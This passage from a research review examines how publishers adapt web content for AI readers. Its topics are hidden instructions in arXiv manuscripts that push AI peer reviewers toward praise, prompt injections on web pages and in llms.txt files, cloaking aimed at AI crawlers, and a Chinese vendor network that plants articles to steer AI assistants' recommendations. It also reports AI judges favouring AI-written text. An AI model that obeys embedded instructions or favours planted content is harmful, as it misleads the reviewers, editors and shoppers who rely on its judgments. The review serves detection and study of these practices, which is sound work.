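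It is also hard to tell whether the practice is growing, because the sample includes only pages that had an instruction in October 2025. Among those with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an instruction then. The other 34% added one during the year, but the sample omits pages that removed theirs over the same period, so the total could have stayed constant.

Google used a better method, running the same scan on several snapshots of Common Crawl. Malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers attempts to steal data or damage computers, not promotion, and Google didn't publish the underlying counts.

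### Hidden messages to AI reviewers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that some researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. For *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2026), Lin searched arXiv for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than the newspaper had. The instructions were in white or microscopic type. Most were only demands for praise or a recommendation to accept the paper, but three were detailed outlines for the review, including which minor weaknesses to mention. The wording was identical in seven manuscripts, which suggests that authors were copying from one another.

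Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, and calls the count of 18 a lower bound. An author gains the most from a hidden message while the paper is under review, and conference submissions are often not public. The search would also have missed messages that authors removed before posting their papers on arXiv. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a review from September 2026, still cites the same 18 manuscripts.

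Some authors defended the messages as traps for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would contain a request for something harmless and easy to recognize, but all 18 messages were requests for favorable treatment. Hiding a message shows only that it was meant for a machine, so its content is better evidence of its purpose.

Tests of whether such messages work have given mixed results. For *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added one of the messages found on arXiv to two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review each paper five times with the message and five times without. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. The test was small, and the ratings had little room to rise.

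*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 12 models and 898 papers. A similar message, hidden in a different way, raised many low-scoring papers to ratings that would normally mean acceptance. The effect varied sharply between models, so an author who doesn't know which model a reviewer uses can't predict the result.

Conferences have responded with bans and screening. In July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared that hiding a message to get a favorable review is misconduct, even if reviewers aren't allowed to use AI. In the same statement, quoted in Willison (2025), ICML accepted hidden messages that only detect AI use. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected without review after apparently scanning it for hidden messages. For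 2026, ICML forbade authors from using hidden messages and said it would run detectors.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), a post by ICML organizers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the conference also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. The instructions subtly changed any review that an AI system wrote. The post reports that 506 reviewers had broken the rules on AI use. The conference rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. This is good evidence that AI systems read manuscripts even where the rules forbid it.

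Hidden messages are also harder to interpret because conferences insert some of them to catch AI peer reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes a reviewer for NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, who found hidden text in a paper. He blamed the authors and initially rejected the paper, but changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. Anyone who counts hidden messages in conference papers now needs the file the authors originally submitted.

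### Files made for AI systems

Some adaptation is easy to find because publishers do it openly. In September 2024, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that websites publish an llms.txt file, which gives language models a short description of the site and links to its main pages. Few people have any reason to open it.

Estimates of how many sites have an llms.txt file vary widely. The Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), part of a yearly report on the state of the web, was among the first large counts. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) requested the file from millions of randomly chosen hosts. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, checked popular websites. PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* (2026) reports on Originality.ai, a company that has tracked over 3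 million sites for a year.

| Source | Date | Sites checked | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPC Land | June 2025 | Over 3 million tracked sites | 0.1% |
| Web Almanac | 2025 | Sites in a large research crawl | 2.1% |
| PPC Land | May 2026 | The same tracking study | 1.2% |
| Common Crawl | July 2026 | About 4.9 million hosts | 11.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | October 2026 | 6,648 popular domains | 17% |

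These figures describe different populations, so the last column doesn't show a trend. The best evidence of growth is the tracking study, in which the number of files rose from 4,088 to 36,120 in under a year.

Much of that growth may not reflect decisions by individual publishers. Common Crawl found that 68% of the files came from templates, and that the website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%. Many site owners may not know they have the file. If 68% of the files in the random sample also came from templates, only about 4% of hosts have a file that didn't.

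If somebody wrote the file by hand, its earliest archived copy shows that the publisher knew about AI readers by that date. A researcher could check whether the visible pages on the same site began to change around then. If the file came from a template, the copy shows instead that the software company knew about them by then.

Rules for AI crawlers in robots.txt can also serve as traces. According to the Web Almanac, 4.5% of desktop sites' robots.txt files named GPTBot, one of OpenAI's crawlers, in 2025, up from 2.9% in 2024. Such rules show that a site's operator is aware of AI crawlers, but many are meant to keep them out.

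Llms.txt files show little sign of helping their owners. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains in which 97% of the files received no requests, and Google has said that it doesn't use them. An llms.txt file is therefore evidence of what its publisher believes AI readers want, and that belief may be wrong.

Most of the files are also harmless. Of the 584,107 files that Common Crawl analyzed, 3,793 contained mild steering, for example toward certain pages, and 102 contained promotion, such as instructions that AI systems always recommend a product. Its search flagged another ten as serious prompt injections, but only four were genuine. Two of the false alarms came from a blog that explains how language models work. Someone has to check the results of even a precise search when the trace is this rare.

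### Fetching the same page twice

A website can send different content to different visitors, a practice called cloaking. Each request includes a name for the visiting program, such as Chrome or ChatGPT-User, which the site can use to decide what to send. Paired fetching tests for cloaking by requesting a page once under a browser's name and once under an AI crawler's, then comparing the copies.

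A simple comparison isn't enough, because many pages change from one minute to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore requested each page as Chrome three times, with requests under 15 other names in between. They measured the difference between two copies on a scale from 0, for the same text, to 1, for no five-word sequence in common. The score for an AI crawler is

score = difference between the AI copy and the more similar of two Chrome copies − difference between those two Chrome copies

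Suppose the AI copy differs from the two Chrome copies by 0.30 and 0.28, and the Chrome copies differ from each other by 0.20. The score is 0.28 − 0.20, or 0.08, which is above the study's main threshold of 0.05. A separate measure covers added text, including text that browsers don't display.

The third Chrome request serves as a placebo, since any difference it shows must be due to chance. The full method falsely flagged 0.9% of sites for the placebo. A simple comparison of two copies would have flagged 7.2% for the placebo and 7.7% to 8.9% for the AI crawlers, so most of its findings would have been noise.

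The table shows results for 4,705 popular sites in October 2026.

| Name given to the site | Sites that refused | Sites that sent altered content |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (placebo) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Sites refused the AI crawlers far more often than they altered the content. Most of the alterations also had little to do with AI, since the unknown bot received altered content almost as often. There are several innocent reasons for a difference:

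- Headlines, advertisements and design experiments change between visits.
- Some sites send a simpler page to any program that isn't a full browser.
- Some pages need a browser to assemble them, so the site sends crawlers a finished copy.
- Security services turn away visitors that can't prove they are who they claim to be. Anthropic's real Claude-User program received 77% of the pages that had refused the researchers' imitation.
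- Some sites ask AI companies to pay for each page, which explains about 4% of the refusals.

After reading the added text by hand, Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two offered documentation for AI programs that write code, and one introduced its documentation to AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI crawlers pages containing a bank's sponsored text, which it left out of the pages it sent to browsers and Googlebot. This difference is hard to explain without involving AI readers.

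Paired fetching finds few cases that an ordinary search would miss. Of 77 sites whose pages contained typical instructions to AI systems, 76 sent the same text to browsers. The method can also miss cloaking by sites that check whether a crawler is genuine, because the researchers could imitate a crawler's name but not its internet address.

### Why the count is only a floor

Four of 4,705 popular sites is less than 0.1%, and embedded instructions appear on about 8 pages per million. For search pages, the detector's corrected results put the prevalence of optimization at around 5% under one set of assumptions. These figures cover different kinds of pages, but the gap is so large that hidden traces probably reveal only a tiny share of adaptation. Such traces can show that some publishers are writing for AI readers, but their absence is almost no evidence about whether other publishers are.

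Publishers who leave such traces are also unlikely to be typical. In the earlier test of 13 search agents, hidden instructions almost never worked, while chains of fake but ordinary-looking sources often did. A publisher who measures results therefore has good reason to choose persuasive text that everyone can see.

The same may be happening in peer review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a progression from hidden instructions to ordinary-looking changes in wording, and cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Conferences now screen for hidden messages, so a decline in them could mean that authors have stopped trying to influence AI reviewers, or that they have switched to rewording the visible text.

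## Separating independent adaptation from a coordinated network

About a thousand site owners may have independently added the hidden instruction that appeared on 1,018 hosts, or one owner may have added it to all of them. Similarly, if visible content such as ranked product lists spreads across the web, thousands of publishers may each have decided to write it, one operator may run thousands of accounts, or many companies may have bought articles from the same few vendors.

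Companies decide independently to hire a vendor, which then determines what their articles look like. According to the personal website aritang, one Chinese GEO vendor told undercover reporters that it had gained more than 200 clients in its first year. DoNews's *GEO黑幕揭开之后的三个月* (2026), which relies largely on the founder of a rival firm, reports that the cheapest vendors produce 300 to 500 AI-written articles a day for each client and charge little more than 1,000 yuan (about $140) a month. At that rate, a vendor with 200 clients would publish at least 60,000 articles a day. Counting each article as a separate decision to write for AI readers would overstate the number of decisions by a factor of hundreds.

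### How GEOHunter found the accounts

Tang and colleagues made the fullest attempt to map such an operation, using a program called GEOHunter to collect paid articles from three Chinese platforms. They first ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor. The two accounts that published them, one on Bilibili and one on 360kuai, are the only ones known for certain to carry paid articles.

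To find more, Tang and colleagues relied on the fact that a paid article has to name the client. The program repeats four steps:

1. Collect an account's past articles and have a language model pick out names that may be clients.
2. Keep only names that are specific, that the articles actually promote, and that ordinary writers rarely mention.
3. Search the platforms for each name and list every account with that name in a title.
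4. Decide whether each account belongs to the network. Those that do go back to step 1.

Tang and colleagues counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs of coordination: promoting two or more clients, sharing the same or a very similar title with another account promoting the same client, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts doing so. They excluded accounts that mostly advertised fake customer-service hotlines, and set aside genuine news outlets that carry sponsored articles.

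Tang and colleagues' search found 8,525 accounts on Bilibili, of which they accepted 2,397. They accepted 3,755 across the three platforms, and their main results cover the 1,985 whose articles they collected.

### Accuracy and coverage

To check the rule, an annotator read the complete article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing the three signs. The annotator judged that 65 belonged to the network and 7 were ordinary accounts. The rule classified 60 of the 65 and 5 of the 7 as network accounts, so its precision and recall are both 60/65, or 92.3%.

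These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a rule that accepted all 72 accounts would have had a precision of 90.3% and a recall of 100%. Rejecting ordinary accounts is the hard part, and the rule rejected only 2 of the 7. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how well the rule does this, since the 95% interval for the rejection rate runs from 8% to 64%. The first sign seems the most likely source of errors, since a cycling enthusiast who reviews two obscure bicycle brands could show it without being paid.

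The program also missed accounts. To estimate how many, Tang and colleagues borrowed a method called Chao2, which ecologists use to estimate how many species their surveys failed to record. Each client name is treated as a separate survey:

estimated total = accounts found + Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

Here Q₁ is the number of accounts found through exactly one name, and Q₂ is the number found through exactly two. Suppose the searches found 100 accounts, 40 of them through one name and 20 through two. The formula adds 40²/(2 × 20), or 40, for an estimated total of 140. If nearly every account had been found through many names, there would be little reason to think that the searches had missed many more.

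The estimate for Bilibili is 3,639 accounts, of which the program found about 66%. It found about 74% on Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by the search company Baidu, and 90% on 360kuai. The real coverage is probably lower. Chao2 tends to give a lower bound on the total when some accounts are harder to find than others, and the searches used names from accounts already in the network, so they kept returning to the same part of it. They also can't find an account that never puts a client's name in a title.

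### The timing test

Accounts that work independently should post about the same client in the same week only as often as chance would produce, given their usual habits. Tang and colleagues looked at the weeks in which an account posted about a client and measured the share in which another account also did. To estimate the share expected by chance, they shifted each account's weeks by a random amount.

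Suppose an account posted about a face mask in weeks 3, 4 and 9. A shift of 20 weeks moves these posts to weeks 23, 24 and 29, and any week pushed past the end of the period wraps around to the beginning. The account still has three active weeks with the same gaps between them, but the shift removes any link to the timing of the other accounts.

| Platform | Actual overlap, median client | Overlap after random shifts | Clients above chance | After correcting for many tests |
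|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 61.5% | 29.4% | 98 of 175 | 84 |
| Baijiahao | 43.8% | 18.0% | 32 of 106 | 16 |
| 360kuai | 50.0% | 29.4% | 30 of 124 | 0 |

With a 5% threshold, only about 9 of the 175 clients on Bilibili should pass by luck. The evidence is weaker on Baijiahao and fairly thin on 360kuai.

The test is partly circular because posting on the same day as other accounts is one of the three signs that get an account into the network. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the Bilibili test without the accounts that qualified by this sign alone, and 101 of 174 clients still exceeded chance. This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because accounts that showed the same-day sign along with another one stayed in the test, and accounts that copy each other's titles may well post at similar times too.

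### What counts as chance

The random shifts also remove any link between posts and calendar dates. Suppose a bicycle maker launches a new model and 20 independent bloggers write about it that week. Their posts would overlap far more than the shifted ones, so the test would falsely detect coordination.

The choice of baseline can change whether a known operation appears detectable. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compared four definitions of chance on 26 covert influence operations that social media platforms had already identified. Analyzing each type of action separately, such as reposting or sharing a link, gave 199 cases. The theory predicted easy detection in 81% of cases when chance meant that each account acted at random times within its active period. It predicted this in only 36% when each account's times were drawn from everyone's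 activity on the same post or link, which allows for shared reactions to news.

The stricter baseline can hide coordination. If a network's accounts wrote most of the posts about an obscure brand, the timing of all posts about that brand is mainly the timing of the network's posts, so the test subtracts the signal it is meant to detect. For GEO, a researcher could avoid this by taking the baseline from accounts outside the network or from news coverage of the brand.

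Iannucci and colleagues also found that a tight cluster of accounts is poor evidence of coordination by itself. In ten cases where the signal should have been too weak to detect, their main method found a significantly dense cluster every time, but it never identified the operation's accounts better than chance.

Busy accounts are another source of false alarms. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) describes two pairs of accounts, each with a hashtag similarity of about 0.74 out of 1. One pair posted little, and chance would produce that much similarity less than 1% of the time. The other pair posted so much that over 90% of random pairs with the same activity were at least as similar. The random shifts handle this problem well because they keep the number of weeks in which each account posts. The rule for joining the network doesn't, because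 an account that writes about hundreds of products will eventually mention two clients.

The best check on an apparent sign of coordination is to run the same test on ordinary accounts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported strategic interaction among the covert operations of thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) added control accounts that had taken part in similar conversations, and found no statistically significant sign of coordination between any pair of states it tested. Tang and colleagues have no such control for their timing test. They could run it on brands of similar size that buy no articles, to see how often independent writers post in the same week.

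### Copies, templates and operators

The copying is harder to explain as a shared reaction to news. Tang and colleagues found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles. Within these pairs, the typical copy appeared 32 minutes after the original. If each copy's date had been picked at random from the dates of the same client's articles on that platform, the typical gap would have been 282 days. One Baijiahao account published 17 articles, and 16 had the same titles as articles from the Bilibili account that ran a test article. The matching articles usually appeared half a minute apart.

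A program that reposts other people's work without permission could leave a similar pattern, but the median network account on Bilibili has 9 followers, so a stranger would seem to have little reason to copy it.

The accounts also share title templates. One, a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Tang and colleagues found that 14% of the paid articles they compared had nearly the same title as an article on another account. Shared titles are weaker evidence of coordination than the copying, since independent sellers who ask the same chatbot for a good title may get similar ones.

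None of this shows that one operator runs all 3,755 accounts. The search links accounts through shared client names, so if a client hires two vendors, the search will count both vendors' accounts as one network. Several GEO vendors are also clients, and 2,628 articles advertise GEO services. The data fit either a single company with a large pool of accounts or several vendors renting space on the same accounts.

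### Accounts that changed and accounts that are new

On the main Bilibili accounts, listicles rose from 16% of paid articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese AI assistants were adding web search. Much of the rise came from accounts that started in 2025, which published half of that year's paid articles and used the listicle format for 79% of theirs. Among the 211 accounts with at least ten paid articles in both years, the median listicle share rose only from 7% to 10%.

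Economists have formulas for this kind of split because an industry's productivity can rise without any company improving, if better companies grow or enter the market. One from Melitz and Polanec (2015) can be written for articles as

change in overall share = (S₂ − S₁) + e × (E₂ − S₂) + x × (S₁ − X₁)

- S₁ and S₂ are the shares of listicles among accounts that published in both years, in the first and second year.
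- E₂ is the share of listicles among new accounts, and e is the fraction of the second year's articles that they published.
- X₁ is the share of listicles among accounts that stopped, and x is the fraction of the first year's articles that they published.

The first term still mixes two things. Staying accounts may write more listicles, or the ones that always favored listicles may publish more. The Kitagawa method, which *Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026) applies to wages, separates them exactly by using the average of the two years:

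S₂ − S₁ = Σ (average weight × change in share) + Σ (average share × change in weight)

where Σ means adding up over the staying accounts, and an account's weight is its fraction of their articles.

The example below uses the published figures for totals and for new accounts. The split between the two kinds of older account is invented.

| | Fraction of 2024 articles | Listicles in 2024 | Fraction of 2025 articles | Listicles in 2025 |
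|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older accounts, mostly other formats | 75% | 7% | 25% | 10% |
| Older accounts, fond of listicles | 25% | 43% | 25% | 60% |
| New accounts | – | – | 50% | 79% |
| All | 100% | 16% | 100% | 57% |

The older accounts together rise 19 points, from 16% to 35%. About 8 of these points come from accounts changing what they write, and 11 from the listicle enthusiasts publishing a larger share of the older accounts' output. New accounts add 0.5 × (79 − 35), or 22 points, for a total rise of 41. Change within accounts is therefore about a fifth of the total in this example. Tang and colleagues put the real figure at 17%.

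The split depends partly on the formula. An older version, used in *Factor-Biased Efficiency Gains from Exporting* (2024), compares newcomers with the previous year's overall average instead of with the accounts that stayed. In the example, new accounts would contribute 0.5 × (79 − 16), or 31.5 points. With either version, most of the change came from who was publishing, but any reported percentage should be accompanied by the formula used to calculate it.

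GEOHunter includes only accounts that have published since the start of 2025, so accounts that quit in 2024 are missing and the last term of the formula is close to zero by construction. If many of those accounts wrote listicles, the true share in 2024 was above 16% and the rise was smaller than it appears.

Change that arrives with new writers doesn't prove coordination. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999, whose authors had no common operator. For slightly more than half of the change over time, an author's year of birth was a better explanation than the year of publication. Writers tend to keep the habits they start with, and new writers bring different ones.

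One vendor may also run several accounts. If it decides to switch to listicles, it may leave its old accounts unchanged and open new ones for the new format. The formula would then attribute the shift to newcomers, even though an existing vendor had changed its format. This seems quite plausible here because the accounts are disposable. Of those that started in 2025, 56% published no paid articles in the last 60 days of the data.

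### What the assistants cited

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in categories that the network's articles target. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages the researchers could retrieve. Network accounts had written 4.5% of them. Adding pages with a network account's byline and copies on other sites raises this to 7.2%, and adding every page that names the client in question raises it to 20%, though the last figure includes genuine coverage of the client.

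These percentages describe nine questions that the researchers picked because the network was trying to influence the answers, so the network's share of all citations must be far lower. The share also varied a lot between assistants. By the strictest measure, the network wrote 18% of the pages cited by Baidu's Wenxin, which draws heavily on Baidu's own publishing platform, and none of those cited by ChatGPT.

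In a second test, on 14 clients with long campaigns, eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers, which looks impressive for obscure brands, and the leading brand in the category in 68%. With only 14 questions, the gap between clients and leaders could be anything from 37 points in the leaders' favor to 7 points in the clients' favor.

The 52% does not show that the articles worked, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these brands without them. Some of the clients also have independent coverage. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that named it and 15% of the time otherwise. The articles could explain this difference, but so could well-known brands appearing in both more pages and more answers. Clients that bought more articles were not named more often, either among the 14 or in a separate test of 40 others.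 If articles caused mentions, we would expect more articles to lead to more mentions, unless a few are enough.

The best evidence that planted articles can cause a recommendation comes from a test using a fictional smartwatch, the Apollo-9. An industry insider promoted it with openly sold GEO software for the March 2026 consumer-rights broadcast (China Media Project, 2026), and assistants were recommending it within days. However, the planted articles had no genuine reviews to compete with, so the test provides little evidence about bicycles or face masks, for which assistants can find many other sources.

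To measure the effect for real brands, a researcher would need to ask the assistants the same questions before and after a campaign, and also ask about similar brands that did not buy one.

### After the broadcast

After the broadcast, the share of the main Bilibili accounts' paid articles with ranking titles fell from 50% to 18%, partly because individual accounts used such titles less. Of 135 accounts with at least 20 paid articles both before and after the broadcast, 81 used fewer ranking titles, and the group's overall share fell from 54% to 40%. The median account changed little, so a minority must have changed a lot.

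One campaign changed much more abruptly. A bicycle brand had paid for 1,185 articles by 188 accounts, and many of the articles described it as the king among "one king and four queens" of bicycle making. The campaign kept using rankings through the broadcast, in 87 of its 118 articles from March to August. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 articles took other forms, mostly news items, buying guides and "corrections" that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then praised the brand. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new titles, 16 had posted rankings for the same brand in August.

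A change this sudden across so many accounts suggests a common instruction, though it doesn't show whether the client or the vendor gave it. The change came at about the same time as a bulletin in which China's internet regulator named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues say they can't link the two events.

The number of accounts publishing paid articles each month didn't fall after the broadcast, and Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reported in June that the publicity had made the business better known. Vendors had changed their sales pitch from influencing models' answers to improving the "accuracy" of models' information about a brand. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) reports that China now has voluntary standards on GEO contracts, pricing and manipulation. Public rules like these could lead unconnected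 vendors to change their articles at around the same time, and a careless observer might mistake them for a network.

### What independent adaptation would look like

The same tests give different predictions for publishers who adapt on their own.

| Test | Independent publishers | Shared vendor or operator |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about one brand in the same week | Close to chance, except around launches and news | Well above chance for months |
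| Titles | Similar features in different words | The same templates, with copies within minutes |
| Brands promoted by one account | Usually its own, or a range that suits its readers | Several unrelated paying clients |
| Who changes | Old and new publishers, at their own pace | Whichever accounts the operator chooses |
| Response to a public warning | Spread over weeks or months, in different directions | Many accounts switch to the same new format at once |

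Athenahealth, the health care software company that wrote 250,000 words for chatbots, should fall in the middle column. Its competitors may also have added product details and cleaned up old pages, but they would have no reason to publish the same title half an hour apart.

Independent publishers can look coordinated if they aim at the same target. Zhang and colleagues found that research agents kept returning to the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products. If five rival sellers each noticed this, all five might comment under that video without knowing about each other. Their comments would promote five different products, though, which is a clue that the commenters don't share a client.

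A vendor can also imitate independence by spreading its articles over random weeks and having a language model write each title from scratch. The tests would then find no sign of coordination, just as they would for independent publishers. They are therefore better for detecting careless coordination than for proving that publishers acted alone.

Many cases will mix independent adaptation with coordination. The 320 lesser-known clients in Tang and colleagues' data may well have decided separately to pay for GEO, so they count as up to 320 decisions when estimating how many businesses are trying to influence AI readers. But if the vendors chose the format for their clients, the sudden takeover by listicles could be the result of only as many decisions as there are vendors.

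## Rival explanations and the tests that separate them

Thousands of publishers can independently make the same change without any of them thinking about AI readers. They may use the same writing tools, follow the same search engine advice, cover the same new products or run the same website software. Pages that haven't changed may also appear to have changed if the observer has switched to a different crawler or detector.

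### AI as a writing tool

AI writing tools are the most serious rival explanation because they spread at about the same time as AI readers and change many writers' prose in similar ways. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise 86 student essays from 2021, using feedback from human experts. When the students revised their own essays, the meaning shifted a little, in various directions. The models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in one direction. The models changed the meaning significantly even when instructed to fix only the grammar.

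Corporate writing shows a similar drift. The Decoder's *Corporate America's favorite ChatGPT phrase doubled twice since 2024* reports that a search of press releases, filings and analyst calls for sentences of the form "It's not just a ___, it's a ___" found about 49 documents in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. These are raw counts, so a growing document library could explain part of the rise. But a company would have little reason to add this phrase for an AI reader, and in a survey, three in four public relations professionals said they use AI at work.

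It would be fairly easy to allow for AI-assisted writing if AI readers were indifferent to it. Several experiments suggest that they aren't.

### Do AI judges favor AI-written text?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. They showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Even when they used a writing prompt that didn't ask for anything attractive to buyers, seven of the eight choosing models picked GPT-4's description 79% to 96% of the time. The smallest model picked it 56% of the time.

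*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed data from a larger version of the experiment, published in 2025. All five models tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Models favored their own text over other models' text by only about 2 percentage points, which chance could explain. If one model favors a description, others probably will too, although all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

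The result for scientific abstracts is less clear because, in the 2024 version, human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60% of the time. The models may simply have been picking the better writing.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés and had models rewrite only the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. The bias, measured as the difference between the two selection rates, was 67% to 82% for the major models after allowing for writing quality. A bias of 82% means that a model chose its own summary about 91% of the time. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

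The advantage of text written by a favored model may be smaller when an AI reader has more information. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 11 models wrote 5,500 cover letters and nine models scored them out of 10. The most favored model's letters scored 0.45 points above average when the evaluators saw only the letter. The largest advantage fell to 0.12 points when they also saw the candidate's CV. The evaluators largely rewarded the same stylistic cues, so an applicant could gain or lose points by switching writing tools.

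The evidence from peer review is mixed. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 100 real conference papers with 100 AI-written papers on the same topics. One AI reviewer, GPT-5.5, gave the AI-written papers an average of 5.77 out of 10 and the human-written ones 5.44, even though the AI-written papers reported predicted results instead of real experiments. Human annotators who didn't know who had written the papers tended to prefer the human-written ones, but they saw only the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the AI-written paper, which probably exaggerates the disagreement. In another test, a model rewrote 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the content, and their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

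The main contrary finding comes from *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, which analyzed over 125,000 pairs of papers and real reviews. Reviewers who used AI rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. This 0.38-point difference can arise without favoritism, because AI-assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. Comparing reviews of the same paper reduced the difference to 0.10 points (p = 0.058). People were still involved in these reviews, so the results are weaker evidence about AI readers acting alone. Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o showed extra generosity to AI-assisted papers across all submissions to one conference, but not among accepted papers.

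Disclosing AI help doesn't seem to hurt a paper's ratings from AI reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only the statement about AI use in 150 submissions. Six AI reviewers gave similar ratings whether the statement mentioned no AI or help with writing, code or research, but gave lower ratings when it said that AI had done everything.

Together, these studies make it likely that some writers gain an advantage with AI readers just by using AI to write. The advantage seems strongest for short promotional texts, which make up much of the web.

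### Selection without intent

If AI readers send more visitors to some pages than to others, the mix of pages can change even if nobody edits anything. Suppose that 20% of product pages are in a style that AI search favors. Each year 90% of these pages survive, compared with 60% of the rest, because owners delete pages that nobody visits. If p is the favored style's current share, and w₁ and w₂ are the survival rates of favored and other pages, next year's share is

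p × w₁ / [p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₂]

The favored style's share rises from 20% to 27% after one year, 36% after two and 46% after three. Copying speeds this up, because someone opening a new online shop may imitate the pages in search results without knowing why those pages appear.

Selection can begin before a chatbot writes its answer, because AI search systems use a retriever, a program that finds pages relevant to a question. Many retrievers are neural networks, and several studies have found that these favor AI-written passages over human ones with the same meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes the hypothesis that these retrievers implicitly treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the bias to training data in which superficial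 features of the text happen to predict relevance. The older kind of retriever, which matches words, has no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

Archived copies can reveal whether selection caused the shift. If it did, the surviving pages would have looked much the same before AI readers arrived, and the shift would come entirely from new pages replacing ones that disappeared. The new pages are harder to interpret, because a shop owner who copies a successful page can end up with the same page as one who designs it for chatbots.

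### Search engines, topics, templates and measurement

Publishers added headings, question-and-answer blocks and clear definitions for ordinary search engines long before chatbots existed. If search engine optimization caused a change, the change should be largest on sites that depend on search traffic. It should also include features that don't help with AI readers, such as repeated keywords.

New topics can change a corpus. For example, a review of a phone naturally contains more figures than a review of a novel. Comparing old and new pages on the same subject should remove this kind of change.

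A new template usually reaches all sites that use the same software at about the same time and affects the same part of every page. An observer can therefore strip out the template and look only at the main text. But the template's designers may have had AI readers in mind, as with the llms.txt files from Wix.

To check for changes in the crawler or detector, an observer can collect and score the same few hundred pages, all known to be unchanged, in every round. Any change in their scores must come from the measurement.

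### Dose, placebo and update tests

A dose-response test checks whether more exposure to AI readers goes with more change. Suppose that sites with no AI readers add question-and-answer blocks to 6% of their pages, sites where AI readers make up 20% of the audience add them to 9%, and sites where they make up 40% add them to 12%. A straight line through these figures gives

change = 6 + 0.15 × AI readers' share of the audience

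Sites with no AI readers have no direct reason to write for them, so their 6-point change probably has another cause. On the most exposed sites, up to half of the 12-point change could be adaptation to AI readers.

Writing can change considerably even when all its readers are human. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to a US master's program from 2020 to 2025. The program banned AI-written essays, and people read the applications. By 2025, 56% of applicants still submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly AI-written. In 2023 and 2024, each such essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for other differences between applicants.

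A dose-response relationship between AI readership and content changes can also be misleading, because companies with many AI readers may be more likely to use AI writing tools. Researchers therefore need to measure tool use separately. They should also measure AI readership before the content changes, as Cao and colleagues did with company reports.

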